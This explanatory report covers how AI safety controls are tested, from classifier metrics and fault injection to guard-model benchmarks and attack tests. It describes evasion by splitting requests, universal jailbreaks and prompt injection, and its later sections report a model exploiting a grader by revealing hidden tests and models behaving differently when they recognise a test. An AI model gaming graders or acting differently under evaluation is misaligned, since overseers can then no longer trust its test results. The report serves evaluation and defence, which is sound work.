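# Testing AI safety controls: function, effectiveness, coverage and integration

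## What the four kinds of test ask

An AI safety control, or safeguard, is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. Examples include a chatbot's trained refusal to explain how to build a bomb, a program that scans conversations for signs of fraud, and a rule that only verified laboratories may use a certain model. Developers test these controls before releasing a system, and regulators, customers and outside researchers have reason to ask about the results.

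Saying that a safety control has been "tested" can mean at least four things. A function test checks whether the control does what its designers specified, and an effectiveness test checks whether it makes harm less likely. A coverage test measures how many of the situations that could arise the testers have tried. An integration test checks what happens when the control runs alongside other controls. A developer can have excellent evidence from one kind of test and none from the rest, so readers can't tell from the statement "our safeguards passed extensive testing" alone which kind of evidence the developer has.

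### The main types of control

In a 2025 report on what it calls mitigations, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, sorted the controls on the most capable ("frontier") models into five types. Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, for example by deleting papers on modifying pathogens from the training data. Behavioural alignment leaves the knowledge in place but trains the model not to share it, as with the refusal above. Detection and intervention uses systems outside the model, such as a program that reads each request and blocks suspicious ones. Access control limits who may use the model and what the model may access, for example by running it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with little or no access to other systems. Ecosystem support covers measures outside the product, such as helping companies that synthesise DNA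 to screen their orders for dangerous sequences.

The Forum acknowledges that fine-tuning (further training) on a small dataset can restore knowledge that a developer tried to make a model unlearn, and that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo refusal training. It also notes that users can paste into a prompt the knowledge that the developer filtered out. Developers therefore layer controls, hoping that one will stop what another lets through, but testing a single layer can't show whether this works.

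### One classifier, four questions

A developer places a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, in front of a chatbot to block requests for help with biological weapons. (The example and its figures are invented.) The classifier scores each request by how likely it is to break a written policy, and the system blocks every request that scores above a threshold. The specification requires the classifier to catch at least 95 per cent of the harmful requests in a labelled set (its recall) and to flag at most one in a thousand of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so catching more harmful requests also means blocking more harmless ones, such as questions from biology students.

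A functional test checks whether a control does what its specification says under stated conditions. The developer runs 1,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless requests through the classifier, which catches 960 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 100 of the harmless ones. Recall is 96 per cent, the false positive rate is 0.1 per cent, and the classifier passes.

Now suppose that 100 determined people want this help, and that without the classifier all 100 would get it from the chatbot. With the classifier in place, four get through at the first attempt, as expected from the functional test. Of the 96 who are blocked, 60 reword the request or split it into innocent-looking steps until something passes, 30 turn to a rival model that has no such classifier, and six give up. In total, 94 people still get help. An effectiveness test measures how far a control lowers the likelihood or severity of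 the harm it targets. On that measure, the classifier has cut the number of people who get help by only 6 per cent, even though its recall is 96 per cent.

How the 96 divide depends on who they are, so an effectiveness test needs a threat model that states who or what could cause harm, with what resources and by what route. The same classifier might deter a bored teenager but hardly delay a trained microbiologist with a month to spare. What matters to someone deciding on a release is the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. Recall on a labelled set is at best one input to an estimate of that risk.

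Test coverage is the share of a defined set of scenarios, attacks or conditions that the tests have exercised. Suppose careful trials show that the classifier stops most of the people in the threat model, but the trials used only single typed questions in English. Real users also write in Arabic, upload photographs of documents, or work up to a request over fifty messages. If the developer's list has four languages and three formats, the trials covered one of twelve combinations, or about 8 per cent, and give no direct evidence about the other eleven. The percentage also depends on the list. A developer can reach 100 per cent by removing untested items, and even a fully tested list leaves out attacks that nobody has thought of.

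Test coverage is easy to confuse with control coverage, which is the share of real use (products, traffic, users, agents) in which the control is switched on. For example, a classifier may run in the chat application but not in the API that other companies' software uses to call the same model. That classifier protects only part of the traffic, no matter how broadly it is tested.

An integration test runs several controls together in the system they protect. Suppose the developer adds a privacy filter that cleans each request before the classifier reads it. The filter is designed to delete anything that looks like an account number, so it also deletes the catalogue code of a pathogen strain. Without the code, the question looks harmless to the classifier, but the chatbot receives the original text and answers in full, even though both controls meet their specifications. The volume of requests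 can also cause problems. At a million requests a day, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent produces about a thousand false alarms, and a team of human reviewers who can read 200 a day cannot keep up. Several controls can also fail together for one shared reason, which is called common-cause failure. If the developer trained the classifier and the model's refusals on the same examples, one unfamiliar phrasing may get past both.

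A control can also fail one kind of test and pass the next. A classifier that misses its recall target may still do its job if an identity check keeps out most of the people it would have missed. However, a classifier that never flags anything can prevent misuse only by deterring people who believe it works. Except in such extreme cases, an assessor who has answered one question still has to investigate the next.

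Red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a control fail, is a method rather than a fifth kind of test. How to interpret its results depends on whether the red team attacks the classifier alone or the whole system, and on whether it resembles the people in the threat model.

### Older versions in security, audit and engineering

Information security had most of these distinctions long before chatbots. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls for computer systems, and SP 800-53A, a companion volume on how to assess them. NIST defines a control assessment as testing or evaluation to determine how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". This wording appears in Revision 4 of the companion volume, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information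 Systems and Organizations* (2014), which NIST withdrew in January 2023. NIST's glossary attributes the same wording to the current Revision 5, Pillitteri's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2022). The assessment page of NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) still included it after an update in September 2026.

A functional test checks whether a control is "implemented correctly" and "operating as intended". The definition limits "producing the desired outcome" to meeting the system's security or privacy requirements, which is narrower than effectiveness because a control can meet a requirement without averting harm. If the classifier is required only to catch 95 per cent of a labelled set, the 94 people who got their answers do not count against it. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross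 and Pillitteri, 2024), a NIST volume for organisations outside government that hold sensitive federal information, is explicit that the claim an assessment supports is "compliance". In the 2014 edition, NIST does want officials to learn how well controls are likely to mitigate risks, but its definition of an assessment does not require anybody to measure this.

NIST's assessors examine documents, settings and mechanisms, interview the people responsible, and run tests. In a test, they exercise a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and compare what it does with what it should do. For the classifier, an assessor would examine the written policy and the threshold, interview the engineers who can change that threshold, and send in requests to see what happens. Each finding is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". Ross and Pillitteri explain that "other than satisfied" also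 applies when the assessor could not get enough information. That is a prudent default, but someone who sees only the verdict cannot tell whether the control failed or the assessor lacked information.

Two attributes describe the assessor's level of effort. One is depth, the rigour and detail of the work. In the 2014 edition, basic testing treats the control as a black box and works from its functional specification, focused testing adds some knowledge of the design, and comprehensive testing uses the source code and detailed plans. Deeper testing permits stronger conclusions. Basic testing can show that a control is in place and free of obvious errors, while comprehensive testing gives grounds for confidence that it works as intended "on an ongoing and consistent basis". Even for comprehensive testing, NIST lists no conclusion about how much harm the control prevents.

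NIST uses the other attribute, coverage, to mean the types and number of objects an assessor looks at (documents, mechanisms, activities and people), rather than the share of attacks tested. An assessor who inspects every server and interviews every engineer may have comprehensive coverage in this sense without having tried one request in Arabic. A footnote in the 2014 edition comes slightly closer to the second meaning by counting the number of test cases as part of coverage for software, but it sets no list of attacks from which to calculate the share tested.

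In penetration testing, assessors simulate a given class of attacker and try to break in. NIST's 2014 edition advises organisations to use the exercise to understand the system, find weaknesses and gauge the effort an adversary would need, but not to verify the security features. The result is specific to the assessors, the time of the test and the agreed rules.

NIST defines a "capability" as a combination of mutually reinforcing controls, typically chosen for a common purpose. The 2014 edition gives the example of secure remote authentication, which uses five controls from the catalogue. Assessors have traditionally passed or failed each control separately, but a capability may survive the failure of one or even several controls. NIST therefore wants assessors to consider the whole set and, when a capability fails, to trace the failure to the control or controls responsible. This is good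 advice when a control has broken, but the privacy filter and the classifier both met their specifications, so an assessor looking for a faulty control would not find one.

Auditors of company accounts divide testing differently. Under *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for audits of internal control over financial reporting, the auditor tests a control's design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. Design effectiveness means that the control can prevent or detect errors or fraud large enough to matter if competent people operate it as prescribed. Operating effectiveness means that the control does operate as designed, and that the person who performs it has the authority and competence to do so. For example, a company may require a second manager to sign every payment over $10,000. Managers may ignore the rule even if it is sound, or they may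 follow it exactly while a fraudster collects in instalments of $9,000, much as the chatbot's users split up their requests.

The PCAOB also ranks the tests by the strength of their evidence, from weakest to strongest: asking people, observing, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking people is not enough on its own to conclude that a control is effective, but it may be enough to carry an earlier test result forward to the year's end if the risk of change is low. Some of the PCAOB's other rules also apply well to AI. An auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control does not work than to conclude that it does. The severity of a deficiency depends on whether the control could fail to catch a misstatement, not on whether one has occurred. Several small deficiencies can combine into a serious one, and the auditor must consider whether controls depend on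 or duplicate each other.

Other auditing rules carry over badly to AI safety. Auditors need not test redundant controls unless redundancy is itself an objective, and in layered AI defences it usually is. The more serious problem is that auditors can ordinarily judge design effectiveness from a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from start to finish, asking questions and reading documents. This is reasonable when the harm is a false figure in the company's own books, but the developer's records don't show that the 30 people took their request to a rival model, so a walkthrough would miss it.

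Engineers use a third pair of terms, verification and validation. Verification checks a product against its specification, while validation checks whether the specification was worth meeting. *System Verification*, in the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), a reference work for the profession, describes verification as solving the problem right and validation as working on the right problem. NASA tells its engineers to keep asking, "Are we building the right product for our users and other stakeholders?" According to *Chapter 5* of NASA's systems engineering handbook, many systems complete verification and then fail at some critical phase of validation, which causes delay and extensive rework. SEBoK's demanding standard for integration is to check every interface and interaction between the parts, which would have caught the problem with the privacy filter.

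### Singly and in combination

The Frontier Model Forum's report shows how AI developers apply these ideas. According to the report, testing single controls helps developers find weaknesses in particular components early. Typical measures are a classifier's recall and its precision, which is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. Precision can be very low when harm is rare. If 100 of the million daily requests are harmful, the classifier in the example flags 96 of them and about 1,000 harmless ones, so its precision is roughly 9 per cent. Calculating precision requires knowing what share of requests are harmful, as well as the recall and the false positive rate.

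Tests of controls in combination give a clearer picture of how the system will behave in realistic use. They can also reveal what the Frontier Model Forum calls "emergent vulnerabilities from components that function correctly in isolation", which NIST's search for a root cause handles least well. As ways to test, the Forum lists internal teams, outside red teams, rewards for people who report flaws, exercises that pit attackers against defenders, and monitoring after release. It reports that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real adversaries to have, so that the resulting estimates are cautious. It also mentions System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a form of hazard analysis that looks for dangers in how components interact rather than in their individual failures, but says this is not yet common practice.

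Effectiveness comes last, under residual risk. Some developers and outside researchers have begun to model how far a set of controls reduces risk compared with the same system without them. They combine data on how much effort it takes to circumvent each control with expert estimates of how many adversaries there are and how capable and patient they are. They then vary the inputs to see which ones affect the result most. The weakness of such a model is that its description of the adversaries rests on expert opinion, but it at least addresses the 94 people, which a recall figure does not.

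The Forum's account is not a survey of practice. The Forum represents the companies it describes, much of the text concerns what developers "may" do, and the account gives no figures for how many do.

### A vocabulary without a standard

No standards body has adopted the four-way division into function, effectiveness, test coverage and integration. The UK AI Security Institute has its own principles for evaluating safeguards, and laws that require developers to test use their own wording. NIST is still adapting its catalogue to AI through a project called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The project took this name in October 2026, after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. The overlays will protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, which are the traditional aims of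 computer security. A chatbot could meet all three aims and still give harmful answers, such as instructions for growing anthrax.

The older schemes line up with the four questions only roughly.

| Question | NIST | PCAOB | Systems engineering | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional test | Implemented correctly, operating as intended | Operating effectiveness | Verification | Tests of individual controls |
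| Effectiveness test | Desired outcome, judged against requirements | Design effectiveness, judged largely from documents and inquiry | Validation | Models of residual risk |
| Test coverage | Coverage, but mostly of objects assessed | Extent of testing | No counterpart in the pair | A remark on gaps in test cases |
| Integration test | Assessment of a capability | Interaction of controls and of deficiencies | Checks of interfaces and interactions | Tests in combination |

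The row for test coverage is the weakest. A bank's accounts and an agency's servers are finite, so an assessor can list them and report the share covered. No such list exists for the ways of asking a chatbot for something, so someone has to draw one up before an assessor can report a meaningful share.

A safety case combines all four kinds of evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. (NIST's near equivalent is the assurance case.) In a report on its Claude 4 model, cited by the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic explained the design of its controls, argued that the residual risk was low enough, and set out what it had to keep doing for the controls to stay effective. A safety case is only as good as the match between its claims and its tests, so even a high recall figure is not enough to support a claim about harm.

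| Kind of test | Claim it supports | Evidence the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Functional test | The control does what its specification says under stated conditions | A written specification; labelled harmful and harmless cases that the designers did not use in training; recall and false positive rate at the threshold in actual use |
| Effectiveness test | The control lowers the likelihood or severity of a stated harm | A threat model; a comparison with and without the control; some account of what people do after a block |
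| Test coverage | The tests exercised a stated share of a defined set of scenarios | The list itself, with reasons for what it leaves out; a record of which items the testers ran, and with what result |
| Integration test | The controls do their job together in the system they protect | Tests of the whole system as users will meet it, at realistic volume; attacks aimed at all the layers at once; a search for shared causes of failure |

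## Bench tests of a single control

Engineers bench-test a part by taking it out of the machine and running it under conditions they choose. A functional test of an AI safety control works the same way. The tester runs the control on inputs whose correct answers are already known, deliberately disturbs it in a few ways, and checks its behavior against its specification. The test takes few resources, is easy to repeat, and produces a number, but much of the difficulty is in deciding what that number measures.

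### Building the test

Nobody can test a specification that reads "the classifier blocks dangerous requests". The tester first has to break it into statements that an observation could prove false. For the invented classifier that screens requests for help with biological weapons, the list might begin like this:

- Every request passes through the classifier before the chatbot answers it.
- At a threshold of 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier flags at least 95 per cent of the harmful requests in a named set.
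- At the same threshold, it flags at most one in a thousand of the harmless requests in a second named set.
- It returns a score within half a second, and the system blocks the request if no score arrives.
- The system records every score, with the time and the version of the classifier.

The tester writes down the expected results before running the test, because a 93 per cent result can easily seem acceptable after the fact. The Australian Government's *Statement 27*, which sets testing rules for government agencies, requires them to measure performance against metrics they defined in advance. It also requires people to check the test design for correctness, consistency and completeness. This second rule deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a mistake in the test can look like a mistake in the control.

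Next, the tester confirms that the control is present, switched on and set as the specification requires. Testers sometimes have good reasons to switch a control off. When the biosecurity group SecureBio examined one of OpenAI's models before release, OpenAI disabled the filters that normally block hazardous biological queries so that the testers could probe what the model itself could do. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states this, but a reader who missed the sentence might take the results as evidence about the filters, when they concern the model without them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's guide *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends that testers normally reach a system by the same route as its users, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier sessions, in an environment isolated enough that the test can't disturb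 live services.

Then come the labelled inputs. The harmful ones should resemble what the control will meet in use, and so should the harmless ones, which testers tend to neglect. A classifier can easily tell a request for anthrax cultures from a request for a cake recipe. Questions from a student revising for a microbiology exam are harder, and they are where the false alarms will come from. Neither set should contain examples from the classifier's training data. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may use generative models to produce varied test cases, which helps with quantity, although somebody still has to label what comes out. (How to choose scenarios in the first place is a subject of its own.)

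### Breaking things on purpose

So far the test has assumed that everything around the control works. In fault injection, the tester deliberately breaks something and watches what the system does next.

| Injected fault | What the specification might require | What the tester looks for |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier takes ten seconds to return a score | The system blocks the request and alerts an engineer | The chatbot answers an unscreened request |
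| The disk that holds the log is full | The system switches to a backup log or stops answering | The chatbot carries on and leaves no record |
| The classifier returns a paragraph of text instead of a score | The system treats the request as flagged | The system finds no flag in the text and lets the request through |
| An engineer sets the threshold to 1.5 | The system rejects the setting and records who tried it | No score can exceed 1.5, so the classifier never blocks anything |

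A control "fails closed" if a fault causes the system to block things, and "fails open" if a fault causes the system to let them through. Which is better depends on the control. A biological weapons filter should probably fail closed, but a profanity filter that shuts down a hospital's chatbot whenever a server is slow may do more harm than letting some profanity through. The specification should define which way the control fails, but quite often the main finding from fault injection is that the specification leaves this undefined.

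There is little published guidance on injecting faults into AI controls. The Australian Government comes close to the last row of the table by requiring agencies to test that a system detects changes to its calibration parameters and transparently rejects values outside the permitted range. Agencies must also test that the system logs warnings, errors and relevant changes, including who made each change, when, and in which version. The government has no rule about what should happen when the log is full. Singapore AISI's list of risks from AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce text) includes tools that return malformed output or become unavailable.

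The malformed reply is a realistic fault. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models, which are language models that companies train to classify requests as safe or unsafe. Two of them, one from NVIDIA and one from IBM, answered some prompts with harmful content instead of a verdict. If a system searches such a reply for the word "unsafe" and doesn't find it, it may well allow the request.

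When a control does not behave as expected, the fault may lie in the control, the label, the expectation or the test equipment. Someone has to read the logs to find out which.

### Exact checks and rates

Some controls are deterministic, meaning that the same input in the same state always produces the same result. Permissions are the clearest case. A system with four types of user and five types of action has twenty combinations, and a tester can try every one. If guests may not delete files, a single successful deletion by a guest is enough to show a defect, without statistical analysis. Many sandbox rules are also deterministic. The tester runs a program inside the sandbox, has it try to reach a forbidden address or write to a forbidden folder, and checks whether the attempt fails.

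An exact check covers only the cases the tester tried. A sandbox can refuse every listed address and still contain a software flaw that nobody listed, which attack tests should look for. Deterministic controls can also be incomplete. The Frontier Model Forum describes static analysis tools, such as Meta's CodeShield, which search code written by a model for known insecure patterns. They give consistent results and run faster than AI-based checks, but they can miss flaws that depend on context. A tester can establish with certainty that the tool finds a given pattern, but has to estimate what share of all insecure code contains one of those patterns.

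Tests of learned controls, such as classifiers and trained refusals, produce rates from the start. Developers don't write explicit rules for how these controls handle each request, so a correct answer to one prompt guarantees little about a paraphrase of it. Some learned controls can also give different answers to the same prompt, because language models often choose their words partly at random. Young kept this randomness low but gave each model each prompt only once, so the study can't distinguish a model that consistently fails on a prompt from one that fails occasionally.

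Three rates matter most. Write TP for harmful requests that the control flags (true positives) and FN for harmful ones that it misses (false negatives). FP stands for harmless requests that it flags (false positives) and TN for harmless ones that it lets pass (true negatives). Then:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall is calculated only from harmful requests and the false positive rate only from harmless ones, so neither depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless requests. Precision does, because it is calculated from both, and that ratio is almost never the same in a test set as in real use.

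Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,989,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |

Precision is 95 / (95 + 10,000), or about 0.9 per cent, roughly a tenth of what it was when 100 requests in a million were harmful. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the same classifier flags 950 of the harmful ones and, on average, one of the harmless ones, for a precision of 99.9 per cent. Both figures are correct, but if a developer advertises only the second, customers can't work out from it how much of their review team's time will go to false positives.

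For half of the flags to be right at the same recall, the classifier could raise only 95 false alarms in almost 10 million harmless requests, or about one in 100,000. That is roughly a hundred times lower than the rate in the example. Anyone who promises such a rate should be able to say how many harmless requests they tested.

### No failures in a thousand

To work out how many tests are enough, suppose that a control fails on a share p of the cases it should handle. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. For small p, the natural logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

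Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a failure rate could be when no failures have been observed. If a control passes n tests without a failure, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After a thousand such tests, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. Supporting a rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. If the control fails one of the thousand tests, the upper bound rises to about 0.47 per cent.

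The bound on the failure rate assumes that the tests are independent. If a tester writes ten harmful questions and has a program reword each one a hundred times, the thousand tests may count as closer to ten independent ones, and ten clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of more than a quarter. The tests must also come from the same population as the cases that matter, so a thousand clean tests in English put no bound on the failure rate in Arabic.

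The same caution applies when a test does record failures. The invented classifier passed its functional test by catching 960 of 1,000 harmful requests, or 96 per cent, where the specification required 95 per cent. Allowing for chance, its true recall on requests of that kind is between about 94.6 and 97 per cent, so the test can't quite rule out that it falls short of the specification.

Developers have begun to acknowledge the general point. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety testing, OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It asked readers to weigh clean results alongside the remaining failures and the limits of its monitoring.

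There is no universal standard for the pass mark, and Singapore AISI suggests two ways to manage without one. Testers can name failures that are unacceptable at any frequency, then fix the system and retest until none appear. Or they can compare the system with its predecessor, a similar system or a human doing the same job.

 "None appear" is subject to the rule of three, and a system can beat its predecessor and still be poor.

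Even with a sensible pass mark, a pass shows only that this version of the control, at this setting, met the stated requirements on inputs like those in the test set. It does not show whether the control would stop people who are trying to get past it, or whether stopping them would prevent any harm. It also does not show whether a new version, or the same version at a new threshold, would still meet the requirements.

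### Guard models on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

"Inputs like the ones in the set" is a demanding condition. Young ran the ten guard models, all publicly available, on 1,445 prompts. Most came from published collections, which included ordinary harmless conversations and jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safety training) that people had used in 2022 and 2023. Young wrote another 145 for the study. Many of these presented a harmful request as academic research or routine business, and all but ten of the 145 called for a refusal.

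The best model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3 per cent of the prompts correctly. Its accuracy was 91.0 per cent on the public prompts but only 33.8 per cent (49 out of 145) on the new ones. The drop is hard to see in the overall figure because the new prompts make up only a tenth of the set. All ten models did worse on the new prompts, though by very different amounts.

Young suspects contamination, meaning that the models' training data included the public prompts or close relatives of them. That is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because the new prompts are subtler as well as unfamiliar. A model that had never seen either group might still do worse on a polite request from a supposed researcher than on a crude jailbreak. Separating the two explanations would require new prompts that match the old ones in style and difficulty. The distinction may not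 matter much to a buyer, since real users will send prompts that are both new and subtle, but it matters a good deal to a developer, because more varied training data might fix one problem and not the other.

Young also recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise, and singles out IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, whose accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. Ranking models by that drop alone would be a mistake.

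Random guessing would show no gap, because it would do equally badly on everything. This Granite model is also one of the two that produced harmful content instead of a verdict.

Overall accuracy has its own trap. By Young's totals, 510 of the 1,445 prompts were harmless, so a program that never flagged anything would score 35 per cent. The weakest of the ten models scored 38 per cent. Models in the LlamaGuard family passed 97 to 99 per cent of the harmless prompts and caught only 4.5 to 21.8 per cent of the harmful ones, which a single accuracy figure would blur. (The sources in Young's breakdown of the dataset add up to 1,545 prompts rather than 1,445, so small differences between models deserve little weight.)

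*GuardNet* (2026) reports a sharper drop. The paper presents a new detector for jailbreaks and prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in text that a model reads) and compares it with a rival, protectai-v2. It scores both by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. Protectai-v2 scored 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data. On 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, a collection that appeared after protectai-v2's release, it scored 0.000, which means it correctly flagged none of the harmful prompts.

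There are reasons to discount this comparison somewhat. It comes from people promoting a competing product, whose own near-perfect results also came from a test with some leakage of public data. And JBB-Behaviors consists of requests for harmful or harmless things, so it may be the wrong test for a detector that looks for planted instructions. The result would then reflect a mismatch between the control's purpose and the test, which fresh training data would not explain.

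The two studies also differ on what counts as unfamiliar. Young classifies the JailbreakBench behaviours as public prompts, while *GuardNet* treats them as unseen. Both can be right, because whether a prompt is new depends on the training data of the model being tested. Outsiders seldom know what that data contains, and a test set that is new one year may be in every model's training data the next.

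Mistral-7B, a general-purpose language model, performed best on those 200 prompts, with a recall of 87 per cent and a false positive rate of 19 per cent. The threshold used was the one that gave the highest F1 on the same prompts, which inflates any model's results. Even with that advantage, the model would raise 1.9 million false alarms on the 10 million requests in the earlier example while catching 87 harmful requests.

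### Labels and graders

Labelling errors affect every rate measured in a functional test, and they matter more when the event being measured is rare. If a tester collects 100,000 supposedly harmless requests from real traffic and one in a thousand is actually harmful, a perfect classifier would flag those 100 requests. The tester would then record a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent instead of zero.

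The usual way to check labels is to have several people label the same items and measure how much they agree beyond chance. Cohen's kappa measures this on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Young reports a kappa of 0.89 for the new prompts, which is high. But high agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct, because annotators who misread the policy in the same way will also agree.

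With a classifier, the tester can usually compare a verdict with a label. With a trained refusal, somebody must first decide whether the model refused, and for thousands of free-text answers that somebody is generally a program. Singapore AISI regards human graders as the most reliable and the hardest to scale. Fixed rules work well for objective criteria, such as whether an email contains an address, and badly for anything that needs interpretation. A rule that counts every answer beginning "I can't help with that" as a refusal will miss the model that apologises and then helps anyway. Language models can grade such answers more flexibly, but they may be inconsistent from one run to the next and may share the biases of the system under test. The shared biases worry me more

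 than the inconsistency, because repeating the test will reveal a grader that wavers, while a grader with the same blind spot as the control will mark its misses as successes every time.

Capable models can also exploit a grader. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete and found that the answer depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating. In some tasks the model's interim submissions included code that revealed hidden tests, and in another the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was testing ability, but a test of a safety control has the same weakness if it uses an automatic grader. OpenAI has published reasoning in which a model speculated that its training environment "may evaluate based on presence of certain keywords". A model that reasons this way could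 learn to produce the keywords.

### When the model recognises the test

Some controls, such as refusing a request or stopping at a warning, consist of a model's trained behaviour. Unlike a permission rule, which works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, this behaviour may be different during a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

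Awareness of being tested seems to be growing, at least in some models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. But the signs are hard to interpret. According to the trade outlet Forkast, the testing group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo was right to decline to call this a clear improvement, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

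In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared agents' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. The agents were working on long tasks and had run into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models succeeded less often in the tests, the reverse of the obvious fear that models behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

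That is a correlation, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agent. Telling it that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but stating the evaluation's objective moved its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the statement was correct. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a consultancy's commentary on the work, reports that GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate moved in this way and puts the possible swing at 74 points. A swing that large could turn a comfortable pass into a clear failure without any change to the model.

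The experiment shows that a model's beliefs about a test's purpose can change its score. Hsu and Arnesen claim only that such beliefs may explain the gap between tests and real use, and the experiment does not show that they account for all of it. The gap was in the reassuring direction for these six models, but it may not be for the next model, or for a test in which bad behaviour would be easier to hide.

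Testers can't avoid the problem just by stating the correct objective. An agent told to watch for warnings may heed them more often, but the test was meant to find out whether it would notice them unprompted. Hsu and Arnesen track the gap directly by pairing test results with comparable decisions from production. This requires records of real use, which a developer has but an outside tester usually does not.

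## Attack tests on working safeguards

A bench test uses a fixed set of inputs, such as 1,000 labelled harmful requests, so the tester can report the rate at which a classifier catches them. But someone who wants help with a weapon adapts after a block, learning from what happens and trying something else until something works.

An average over a fixed test set is the wrong measure of how well a safeguard works against such a person. The hypothetical classifier missed 40 of the 1,000 harmful requests in its test. If those 40 share a feature, an attacker who discovers it can add it to every later request. The classifier's recall on that attacker's requests then falls from 96 per cent to nearly zero, even though the classifier is unchanged. Defences with near-perfect scores on fixed tests have often failed once testers adapted to them.

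In an attack test, the tester recruits or builds an attacker, gives it access to the working system, and records whether it gets past the safeguards and how much effort that takes. The most serious result is a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that gets a model to answer most of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. A jailbreak that works for only one request is much less useful to someone who needs help with many steps.

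### The UK institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes how a developer can show that its safeguards against misuse are good enough. The institute is a government body that tests frontier models before and after release. Its process has five steps:

1. State the requirement. The developer turns a usage policy, such as a ban on using the model for cyber attacks, into a claim that the safeguards prevent such use. The claim should name the threat actors and any assumptions.
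2. Set out the safeguards. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, access safeguards keep threat actors out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep both working over time.
3. Document the evidence that the safeguards are sufficient.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because people develop new jailbreaks after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim. The institute encourages developers to show this justification to outsiders and to publish a version of it, with redactions if necessary.

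The institute accepts several kinds of evidence for the third step, including red-teaming of the whole system or of single components, fixed evaluations on existing datasets, and automated attacks that use AI. It wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

If a safeguard is required to withstand a determined attacker, a good score on a fixed dataset is weak evidence that it can. Stating the requirement first is important because a developer can otherwise describe almost any result as a success.

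### Who tried, and how hard

When testers fail to break a safeguard, they may have been two novices trying for an afternoon or a hundred specialists working for a summer. To interpret the result, a reader needs to know the requirement and the threat model, the testers' skill, time, access and incentives, the stopping rule, and what counted as a success. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives most of this information for a test of Anthropic's safeguards. The classifiers screen both requests and answers, and Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

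The threat model was a non-expert who wants to carry out a long technical process, such as making a chemical weapon, and cannot check the model's answers. That person needs detailed and reliable help with most of the steps. The safeguards therefore had to prevent universal jailbreaks, and a few leaked answers did not count as a failure.

Anthropic ran the test as a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for the flaws they report. It received 800 applications, invited 405 people and counted 183 of them as active, including academics, professional red-teamers and newcomers. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. That is about 26 hours per active participant. The estimate may be too high because its calibration relies on participants' own reports.

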